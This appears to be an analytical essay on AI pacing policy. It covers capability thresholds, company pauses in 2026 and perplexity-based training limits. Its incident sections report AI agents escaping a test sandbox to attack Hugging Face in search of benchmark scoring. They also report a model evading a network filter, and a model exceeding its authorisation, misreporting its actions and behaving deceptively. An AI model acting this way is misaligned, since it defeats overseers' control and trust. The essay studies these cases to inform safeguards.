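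METR then investigated for 11 weeks, with access to internal data and staff. It compared how fast Anthropic's models had improved before and after October 2025 on an index that combines many benchmark scores. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause and attributed most of the speed-up to AI.

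A threshold of two lies well inside that interval. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Cotra, whose colleagues at METR did the work, read the report and Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold. But someone who wanted proof of a doubling could say the evidence falls short. The answer also depends on whether AI has to cause the whole doubling. If AI accounts for between half and all of the extra 0.9, it alone has raised the pace to between 1.45 and 1.9 times the old one.

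The result also depends on which models the company counts. METR's data included three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October. An earlier estimate without the latest unreleased models was about 1.7. A company that checked this threshold only when it released a model would have seen a slower rise.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding things up. He promised a report on where the company stands against its own policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Outsiders can't easily judge that themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic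 in October 2026* (2026) discloses. McCandlish argued that publishing the evidence would show other developers how to go faster. That is a fair point, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word.

The August statement is hard to reconcile with the decision on Claude Opus 4. In 2025 Anthropic applied stronger protections to that model because it couldn't show that the model was well below a threshold. A central estimate just under two would easily have failed that standard, since Anthropic itself was unsure whether the true figure was above or below two.

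A threshold based on the rate of progress also has a built-in delay, because a company can't tell whether a doubling of that rate is sustained until it has lasted for a while. If the company waits a year to be sure, it will have made as much progress as it used to make in two years before it responds.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The event that did most to stop training in 2026 happened during a capability test. In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, another benchmark of how well models exploit software flaws, with about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated, but they got out of the test environment. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. METR's August investigation found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board.

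Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly the next day. It later brought in the security company CrowdStrike and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate (OpenAI 2026, updates to the first statement).

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would help them pass the benchmark. METR thought the agents attacked more to find out how the scoring worked than to copy the answers. A Hugging Face employee who studied the records described an agent that explored cautiously and wasn't trying to break anything.

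The behaviour had already emerged in OpenAI's research environment in May, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026), and OpenAI concluded that it was a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developer intends) as much as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting flaws and leaving their test environments. The outside review did not cover most of that period, because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to review only 7 to 13 July (Fortune (2026)).

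None of the models involved in the attack had a Critical rating. Astra, the first model to get one, was not among them. The lack of a rating probably made little difference, because OpenAI already had suitable safeguards for models of this ability but applied them at the wrong stage of development. OpenAI believes that the safeguards it used on its products would have prevented the attack. It had not monitored every test and training run in which models used tools, because it considered other kinds of work riskier.

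Timing is also a problem for any trigger that depends on a test result. A developer that waits for the score before adding protections runs the test without them, and in this case the damage happened before there was a score.

### OpenAI's halts in August and September

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its leading models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let each piece of work resume once it met new security rules. OpenAI also paused for two weeks reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

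OpenAI gave two reasons for the pause in its announcement of 18 August, the Hugging Face incident and the preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, it linked the two-week pause to the incident and to the need to strengthen its training systems. The test results therefore seem to have added to the reasons for a pause that would probably have happened without them. They had a clearer effect on Astra itself, because once OpenAI thought the model might be Critical, it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools.

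OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to stop the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that nothing was wrong.

The procedure was soon tested. On 20 September, a research model in training that was supposed to be offline got round a network filter and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but about two and a half hours passed before the run stopped, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If this was one of the most serious alerts, the response took far longer than the half-hour OpenAI had allowed for those. OpenAI then halted other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models for the 11 days mentioned earlier.

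On 28 September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Astra was a different model from the one in the incident eight days before. In tests, Astra sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised without asking, and it did not always report accurately what it had done. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off. OpenAI wanted a model that gives up less easily on hard tasks, but a more persistent model is also more likely to carry on when it should stop and ask.

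OpenAI did use tests to make this decision, but the tests measured the model's behaviour rather than its ability. No capability threshold would have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI had released the model's predecessor, which was already Critical.

### Anthropic's pauses

Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that became public in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by AISI. Anthropic's post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, describes a narrower pause, limited to the riskier reinforcement-learning environments (the simulated settings in which a model practises). It also describes a halt to cyber tests by outside groups. In August the company also raised its published estimate of the risk that its models act against its intentions from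 "very low" to "low" (The Indian Express).

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay training its next generation of models, though no incident had prompted the delay. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security before that training began, and that it did not yet meet the standard (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage, from November to January. It will wait longer if its safety progress by then is unsatisfactory, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

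In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He means a general stop, and would rather slow the whole industry down. But a company that won't start training a model until its security is good enough is doing for that model roughly what Anthropic promised in its old policy and no longer promises in its new one.

The delay came less than four weeks after METR's report on the speed of research at Anthropic, but Amodei did not present the delay as the result of crossing a threshold. He argued that six weeks is a lot when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares, first sold to the public on 19 November, rose almost 16% on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed.

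### Triggers and responses

| Date | Decision | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Google prepares for its cyber threshold | Test result (early-warning score) | Work on safeguards |
| May 2025 | Anthropic applies ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 | Test results that couldn't rule danger out | Safeguards |
| July 2025 | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High in biology | Test results that couldn't rule danger out | Safeguards |
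| February 2026 | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber | Test results that couldn't rule danger out | Safeguards |
| July–August 2026 | OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning | Incident and security gap, with test results as a further reason | Pause |
| August 2026 | OpenAI stops Astra work that lacks new controls | Test results and security gap | Pause |
| August 2026 | Anthropic pauses riskier training | Incidents | Pause |
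| September 2026 | OpenAI rates Astra Critical | Test results and expert assessment | Safeguards and restricted release |
| September 2026 | OpenAI halts work on its most capable models | Incident and security gap | Pause |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Alignment finding | Pause in release |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delays pretraining | Security gap and alignment standard | Pause |

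### Do these cases favour score-based triggers?

Capability tests contributed to every decision to add safeguards, but to only two of the six pauses, both at OpenAI in the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI did not base either pause on a single score. This record appears to offer little support for using a benchmark score to trigger a pause.

However, almost none of the companies had promised to pause at a particular score. The large developers described their thresholds in words and left the decision to managers, so these cases show how that arrangement works but give little evidence about rules based on scores. A rule that required a halt at 90% on ExploitBench would have caught Astra too, perhaps a few days sooner, because the evaluators wouldn't have had to wait for the experts. It is unknown whether the rule would also have stopped earlier models that were harmless.

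The stronger evidence against relying on capability scores is the cases they would have missed. The model that reached a chatbot in September and the one that OpenAI shelved a week later were a problem because of what they did with their abilities. To catch such models, a developer needs to test behaviour, monitor training and be willing to stop when something unexpected happens. Scores could still have helped before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's High rating in cybersecurity was five months old by then, and the company could have used it as the signal to secure its test environments as well as its products.

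Nobody has established whether Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent or GPT-5.3-Codex had the dangerous abilities their safeguards were meant to address, so we can't count how many of these precautions were false alarms. We also can't tell how many attacks the safeguards prevented.

Almost everything known about the companies' motives comes from the companies. A business may prefer to describe a delay as a voluntary step to meet a higher standard, because admitting that a threshold forced it would make the next exception harder to justify. The table also includes only decisions to act, so it leaves out any case where a company saw a worrying result and carried on without telling anyone. OpenAI has made a similar complaint about its rivals, writing that it increasingly makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

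## Could one general measure, such as perplexity or training compute, set a common limit?

Task benchmarks make a poor shared standard for AI companies, because models can saturate them within months and each covers only the abilities its designers thought of. Some researchers would therefore use one general measure, such as the computing power used to train a model or how well the model predicts text. Such a measure does not depend on a fixed set of questions. If abilities generally improve along with it, it may also provide warning of abilities that nobody is testing for.

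### Drawing the line at GPT-4, then at training compute

The open letter of March 2023 set its limit at systems "more powerful than GPT-4", without defining "powerful". OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or the computing power used to train it, so a rival that wanted to comply could not have checked whether its next model exceeded the limit. In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested a collective agreement to limit the growth of AI capabilities, according to Tiền Phong's *OpenAI kêu gọi kìm hãm trí tuệ nhân tạo*. They wanted people around the world to decide on the limits, but said they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for that.

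Governments settled on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models that took more than 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Crossing either threshold brought extra duties but did not require developers to stop training.

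A developer can estimate the compute before training starts, commonly by counting six operations per model weight for each token of training text. A model with 500 billion weights trained on 30 trillion tokens would take 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the former American threshold.

But better training methods produce an equally capable model with fewer operations. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every eight months, it falls about 23-fold in three years. A model that took 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would then take about 4 × 10²⁴ in October 2026, which is below even the European line. A regulator could lower the line to keep up, but it would be hard to know how far. The Epoch AI estimate mentioned earlier allows a halving time of anywhere from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which means a reduction of between 6-fold and 256-fold over three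 years.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn that rules based on a model's training compute might quickly go out of date, and they doubt that an agency could easily update them. They would rather regulate the large companies that build the most powerful models.

Anthropic has since given figures that support their worry. Sam McCandlish wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Nobody outside the company has confirmed this, but if it is right, a halt at 10²⁶ would have missed most of the models that Anthropic's safeguards were built for.

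Training compute can also be misleading because a model may improve by reasoning longer when it answers a question. Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that lawmakers had relied on the assumption that larger pretraining runs were the path to more capable models, just as companies were turning to longer reasoning.

### How perplexity works

Perplexity measures the result of pretraining, so it takes better methods into account. A language model reads text and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Testers use text that was not in the training data and record how much probability the model gave to the token that really did come next:

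```
L          = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N
perplexity = exp(L)
```

- N is the number of tokens in the test text.
- p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first correct token, p₂ to the second, and so on.
- L is the cross-entropy loss, also called log-perplexity. Lower is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score 0.

Suppose a model is given the start of a line of code, "for i in", and the line continues "range(n". If the model splits this continuation into the three tokens "range", "(" and "n" and gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is (0.693 + 0.105 + 1.609) / 3, or about 0.80. The perplexity is exp(0.80), or about 2.2, so the model's average uncertainty is about the same as in a choice between 2.2 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave "n" a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.2 would have a loss of about 0.57.

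### OpenAI's proposal

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published loss figures for its models since GPT-3.5 in a post by Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist. Companies usually treat such figures as trade secrets. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that the test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code. The last column of the table lists the abilities Pachocki associates with each level of loss. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the percentages are exp(−L), where L is the loss. This is a kind of average of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

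| Base model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 47% | New results on open mathematics problems |
| Next expected window | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki relies most on the results in mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved problems for more than a year, and when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, the model began solving them one after another. He thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027, because people in that field have often missed simple ideas for years. Each discovery would produce a better model, which could make further discoveries. He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but doubts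 that this work will keep up.

He therefore wants an industry standard that sets a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and states what developers must achieve before anyone goes past it. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. Once developers reached that milestone, they could move on to the next limit, which would have its own milestone. He has not proposed a number for the first limit.

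This kind of limit has a practical advantage over a benchmark score, because a company could predict whether a model would cross it before training the model. Loss falls fairly smoothly as developers add compute, so a company can use small experiments to predict a large model's loss. It could then cancel or shrink a run that would cross the limit. With most capability tests, a developer learns the result only after the model exists.

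Models might reach the limit soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about two years and nine months at the earlier rate, but less than five months at the recent one.

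A few months of data are weak evidence of a trend. According to thezvi, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sudden bend comes from how OpenAI measured loss, though thezvi thinks this is possible but unlikely. OpenAI attributes the change mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only a little to automation. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures as evidence that pretraining still brings gains. In early 2025, Caputo cited growing evidence that pretraining might be reaching its limits. That now looks wrong, though he was right that reasoning would matter a great deal.

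### Comparing companies

Pachocki lists four weaknesses of his own measure. The first is that companies' figures are hard to compare, because companies use different training data, test texts and tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens). In the example above, the model gave "range(n" a total probability of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.09. If a rival's tokenizer split the same seven characters into two tokens, "range(" and "n", and the rival's model gave them the same total probability, its loss would be 1.20 instead of 0.80. The two models would be equally good at predicting the text, but only one might be under the limit.

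Dividing by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens solves this problem. A probability of 0.09 corresponds to about 3.5 bits of information, or 0.5 bits for each of the seven characters, whichever tokenizer a company uses. This measure is called bits per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested it when he reported the first result from a company other than OpenAI. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's code and got a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies already use the same tokenizer.

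Even OpenAI's series may mix tokenizers. Thezvi notes that the company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the early figures may not be adjusted for the change.

Choosing the test text is harder. A model trained on a lot of code similar to OpenAI's will get a low loss on OpenAI's code, while a model trained mainly on biology papers may get a high loss even if it is more dangerous. Pachocki makes a related point about GPT-2 and GPT-3. Because of what they were trained on, how well they predict code is a poor guide to their general ability. A common test would need many kinds of text, and every company would have to keep that text out of its training data. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could put together such a test fairly easily. That seems right for measuring general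 progress, but agreeing on the mix of text would be harder once a company's next model depended on the result.

### Gains after pretraining

A more serious problem is that perplexity gives no credit for what developers do after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed OpenAI's, but argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He compared it with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) gives his figures for four OpenAI models:

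| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index because OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason at length. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, but their index scores were 130, 133 and 140. If someone had used perplexity to interpret the 2023 letter, o3 would have counted as barely more powerful than GPT-4.

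The table also contains some evidence for perplexity. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answer without reasoning at length, and the one with the lower loss scores 10 points higher. Loss seems to be a useful guide when companies use similar training methods after pretraining, but a poor one when those methods change.

Pachocki concedes that perplexity misses the gains from reasoning. Larsen and colleagues reply that this makes the limit incomplete but not harmful, since developers could add limits on other kinds of training later. But they think today's base models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with further training. Such a system could then probably build smarter systems without breaking the perplexity limit. If so, the limit would fail in the situation Pachocki wants to prevent.

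Kaplan worries that the limit could also make models less safe. A company that can't improve pretraining will put more effort into reinforcement learning, and badly designed training tasks can teach a model to chase rewards in ways its developer didn't intend. He cites automated tests for misaligned behaviour in which Anthropic's larger models did better:

| Model | Misalignment score (lower is better) |
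|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

This is weak evidence that better pretraining improves behaviour. The comparison covers only four models, which may differ in more than size, and Kaplan says larger models' greater awareness of being tested complicates it. But his general point doesn't depend on these scores. A limit on one stage of training gives companies a reason to shift work to another, and the incidents of 2026 mostly involved agents whose persistence and tool use came from the later stages.

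### Nobody knew what the numbers would mean

Pachocki writes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, raised the same point as an objection. A regulator can't tell from a loss of 0.69 whether a model can design a pathogen, and nobody can look up the loss at which that becomes possible.

A fall in loss can therefore be a sign that new abilities may be coming, but it can't show which ones. Pachocki sees this as a reason to stop and prepare, because companies may not yet be testing for whatever appears at 0.69. Critics can answer that the link between loss and new abilities is uncertain. As thezvi points out, almost everything about AI improves over time, so loss would fall as mathematical ability rose even if one did not cause the other. OpenAI's loss also hardly changed between GPT-4 and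 GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, though the models became far more capable. Large surprises can evidently come without a fall in loss, so a steady loss is not a good reason to feel reassured.

Nobody knows the lowest achievable loss, either. It is above zero because some text is impossible to predict, such as the name a programmer chooses for a variable. A model whose loss falls from 0.76 to 0.69 has removed 44% of the avoidable loss if the minimum is 0.60, but only 15% if it is 0.30. Pachocki expects smaller falls in loss to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the minimum. If he is right, limits set at equal intervals of loss would allow increasingly large jumps in ability, so developers would have to set later limits closer together without knowing how close.

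### Evading the limit

Companies normally want a low loss, but a limit would give them a reason to want a higher one, which is another case of Goodhart's law. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because the formula takes the logarithm of the probability the model gives to Z, which is zero.

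A less noticeable version would also work. Suppose a model's true loss is 0.69, and its developer makes it assign the correct token a probability of one in a million, instead of about a half, once in every 100 tokens. That adds about 0.13 to the average loss, so the model would score 0.82, the same as Microsoft's MAI-2 Base. The developer could reverse the change after the test with a little more training.

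An auditor who can read the training code and data should catch this, and could also retrain the model briefly to see whether its loss drops. Honest changes may be harder to judge. A company might have good technical reasons to switch to predicting several tokens at once or filling in missing words. Its loss would then no longer be comparable, and someone would have to decide whether it had broken the rule. OpenAI's post does not name anyone to make that decision.

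Like a pause, a limit on training runs would let better methods build up unused. Larsen and colleagues warn that these methods could leak to a less careful company. They would prefer to limit research on pretraining methods as well, though almost every way of slowing AI lets some unused progress build up. They still think a perplexity limit would be worthwhile if a reasonable third party enforced it, partly because the industry could amend a flawed standard once it was in place.

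### Two statements on 30 November

Eight days after Pachocki's post, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each said how they would slow AI down. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had started this debate in September with his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a set level of capability.

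Amodei said he changed his mind in September because AI was starting to help build its successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his warning that within six to 12 months, misaligned agents might be able to do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He asked for independent evaluators inside every company, common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and negotiations with China, but he did not propose a measure of progress.

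In OpenAI's statement of 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed using perplexity, their "closest approximation of model IQ", alongside other evaluations. Progress past each threshold would require proof of adequate safeguards, which for the first threshold would concern monitoring. The limits apply to how far AI exceeds people, so they could rise if human capabilities grow or safeguards improve. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman called this "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

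Amodei, in his second essay, published the same day, asks for a law with at least five elements. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describe them:

1. Companies assess the risks before each new training run and before using a model internally, as well as before release, and publicly report serious incidents.
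2. Government agencies or licensed independent bodies test models, and a regulator can block those it finds too dangerous.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's.
4. Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.
5. Companies must meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

The two plans differ most in what ends a delay. OpenAI's limit would hold until monitoring reached its milestone, however long that took. Amodei's waiting period would end on a set date, though Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that an agency could extend it. A date is much easier to enforce, but the wait could end before anyone knew whether the model was safe. A milestone ties the delay to the problem, but companies would face pressure to declare that they had reached it. Amodei's fifth element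 is closer to OpenAI's plan, and the two could work together.

### What a waiting period does

The waiting period would matter most if AI became able to build its own successors quickly. The table shows how many generations of models a company could produce in a year if only the newest model could build the next one:

| Time to build a successor | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
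|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

A 90-day wait between generations halves the number of generations if each model takes 90 days to build, and cuts it by 90% if each takes 10 days. In practice the effect would be smaller, because older models could continue the research during the wait. The wait also doesn't limit how much each generation improves on the last.

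Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself, with an exemption for safety work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't check it and that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety. This objection is a good argument for the embedded evaluators in Amodei's proposal, who could check both.

With a waiting period, lawmakers wouldn't have to decide what loss or score is dangerous, but they would still need a measure to define which new models are powerful enough to trigger the wait. If the wait applied only to models much better than the last, a company could avoid it by advancing in many small steps. Perplexity could help detect this, as long as the law added up the small steps and used a second measure for gains after pretraining.

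### Agreement or law?

An agreement could start sooner than a law, but it binds only the companies that join. Hindustan Times leaves open whether rival companies and the developers of freely downloadable models would accept a perplexity limit. Even willing companies face the antitrust problems described earlier, and Amodei said in September that some forms of coordination would need government support. By early November, lawyers had published advice for the companies in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026).

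A law would cover companies that don't want to take part, but it has to pass first. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown Amodei proposed in September, and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back China's AI. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Some critics want much more, including Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, who have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei doesn't explain who would restrain officials with the power to block models, and that leading companies would end up writing the rules to keep out competitors.

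In his commentary on the essay, thezvi supports the proposals but doubts they would have much force. A company that obeys the letter of the law could write a risk report that reveals little, and someone would have to decide whether it was good enough. This problem is worse for written reports than for perplexity, which an auditor can at least recompute.

### Using several measures

Kaplan and Pachocki disagree about loss, but Kaplan's reply is closer to OpenAI's position than that disagreement suggests, since OpenAI also wants other evaluations alongside perplexity. According to IT之家, Kaplan would combine capability indexes for finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI speeds up research. He would also add embedded auditors and a delay before companies use a new model to build the next one.

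He agrees with Pachocki that more capable base models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.1 is also better than earlier models at controlling what appears in its written reasoning when told to. But he thinks companies can still catch specific misconduct, such as escaping a test environment or tampering with an evaluation, if they strengthen their monitoring models as the monitored models grow.

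A capability index would have caught o3, but it is built from benchmarks, which saturate and need replacing. Its scale is also partly a choice. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares such an index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in ability as going from 115 to 130. The post makes similar objections to loss and time horizons.

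Perplexity and a capability index fail in different ways, which is a reason to use both. A limit on predicted perplexity can stop a large pretraining run before it starts, and an index can measure capabilities that a company adds after pretraining. A rule that applied when either measure reached its limit would be harder to evade than a rule based on one, but would produce more false alarms. It would still need direct tests for particular dangers, because a model with unremarkable scores on both could be unusually good at designing pathogens.

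## Where should the boundary go when the meaning of the score is uncertain?

Whichever measure developers use, someone has to choose the score that triggers a response, usually without knowing how dangerous a model with that score would be. The choice depends on how likely the danger is and how bad each kind of mistake would be, but a score is evidence only about the first.

### Choosing what to test for

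Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, starts from the danger rather than the test. He uses "tripwire" for a capability that should trigger strong and possibly costly protection, and gives five criteria for a good one:

- A model with the capability would plausibly create a new risk to society if its developer released it widely without protection.
- Reducing the risk to a low level could take difficult measures, such as securing the weights against a state. If a quick, cheap measure would be enough, the developer can take it as soon as the risk seems at all plausible.
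- Without those measures, the damage could be very high. He looked for a real chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing over $10 billion.
- The description is specific enough to guide the design of a test.
- The capability might emerge fairly soon.

The damage has to be high even after society responds to the first incidents. If a model made fraud much easier, for example, banks would probably invest in better detection before the losses became catastrophic.

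A threshold such as "passes the bar exam" does not meet the first criterion, because nobody has described how a model that passes would cause a catastrophe. "Saturates a leading benchmark" does not meet it either, unless the benchmark tests a dangerous skill.

Karnofsky pairs each tripwire with limit evaluations, the hardest relevant tests that evaluators could in principle run and use within about a year:

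| Tripwire capability | Possible limit evaluation |
|---|---|
| Guide a non-expert to a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon | Amateurs use the model to complete a safe laboratory task of similar difficulty |
| Raise a moderately resourced state's weapons programme to the level of top experts | People with some expertise use the model on safe tasks that normally need top experts |
| Raise such a state's hacking to the level of the best intelligence services | Comparable staff use the model to attack the networks of partners who have agreed to it |
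| Greatly speed up the discovery of valuable software flaws | Specialists use the model, and evaluators check whether they find flaws much faster |
| Make professional persuasion far cheaper | An expert builds a campaign around the model, and a trial measures the cost per changed vote |
| Automate or greatly accelerate AI research | The model attempts researchers' real work, or the developer tracks its own pace of progress |

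The second of these has a precedent in the Nth Country Experiment, in which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without classified information.

A model that does well on a limit evaluation might still be unable to cause harm outside the test. But evaluators would have no harder practical test to run, so Karnofsky thinks developers should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability, and act on it. Limit evaluations also help evaluators design rule-out tests that are easier to run, each of which can check for a skill that a model would need to do well on the limit evaluation.

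Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, also wants tests that can "rule in" a risk. It cites Cybench, a set of hacking tasks that measures an early step towards catastrophic ability but doesn't directly test whether a model can find the most valuable unknown flaws.

The main problem with limit evaluations is that they can take too long. The laboratory trial with 153 novices closely resembled the first evaluation in the table, and it took over a year, so a company couldn't run one before each release. Karnofsky presents his list as a sketch, without in-depth analysis of each threat. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.

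### What a pass does to the estimate

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of models at a certain stage of development are dangerous. A quick test passes 95% of the dangerous models and 50% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 such models, the results would be:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 450 | 450 | 900 |
| Total | 545 | 455 | 1,000 |

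Of the 545 models that pass, 95 are dangerous, so a pass raises the probability of danger from 10% to about 17%. Of the 455 that fail, only five are dangerous, so a fail lowers the probability to about 1%.

If models improve until 95% of the harmless ones also pass, the test is saturated. A model that passes still has a 10% probability of being dangerous, and so does a model that fails, because five of the 50 that fail are dangerous.

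The 10% may also be too low by then. If even harmless models pass nearly every time, models in general have improved, and a larger share of them may be dangerous.

A limit evaluation can move the estimate much further. It is easiest to see this with odds, which are the probability of danger divided by the probability of no danger:

```
odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of dangerous models / pass rate of harmless models)
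```

Dangerous models pass the quick test 1.9 times as often as harmless ones (0.95 / 0.50). Suppose that 80% of dangerous models pass a limit evaluation but only 2% of harmless ones do, a ratio of 40. If a model has already passed the quick test and the two tests err independently, passing the limit evaluation raises the probability that the model is dangerous from 17% to about 89%, while failing it lowers the probability to about 4%.

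### How likely is likely enough?

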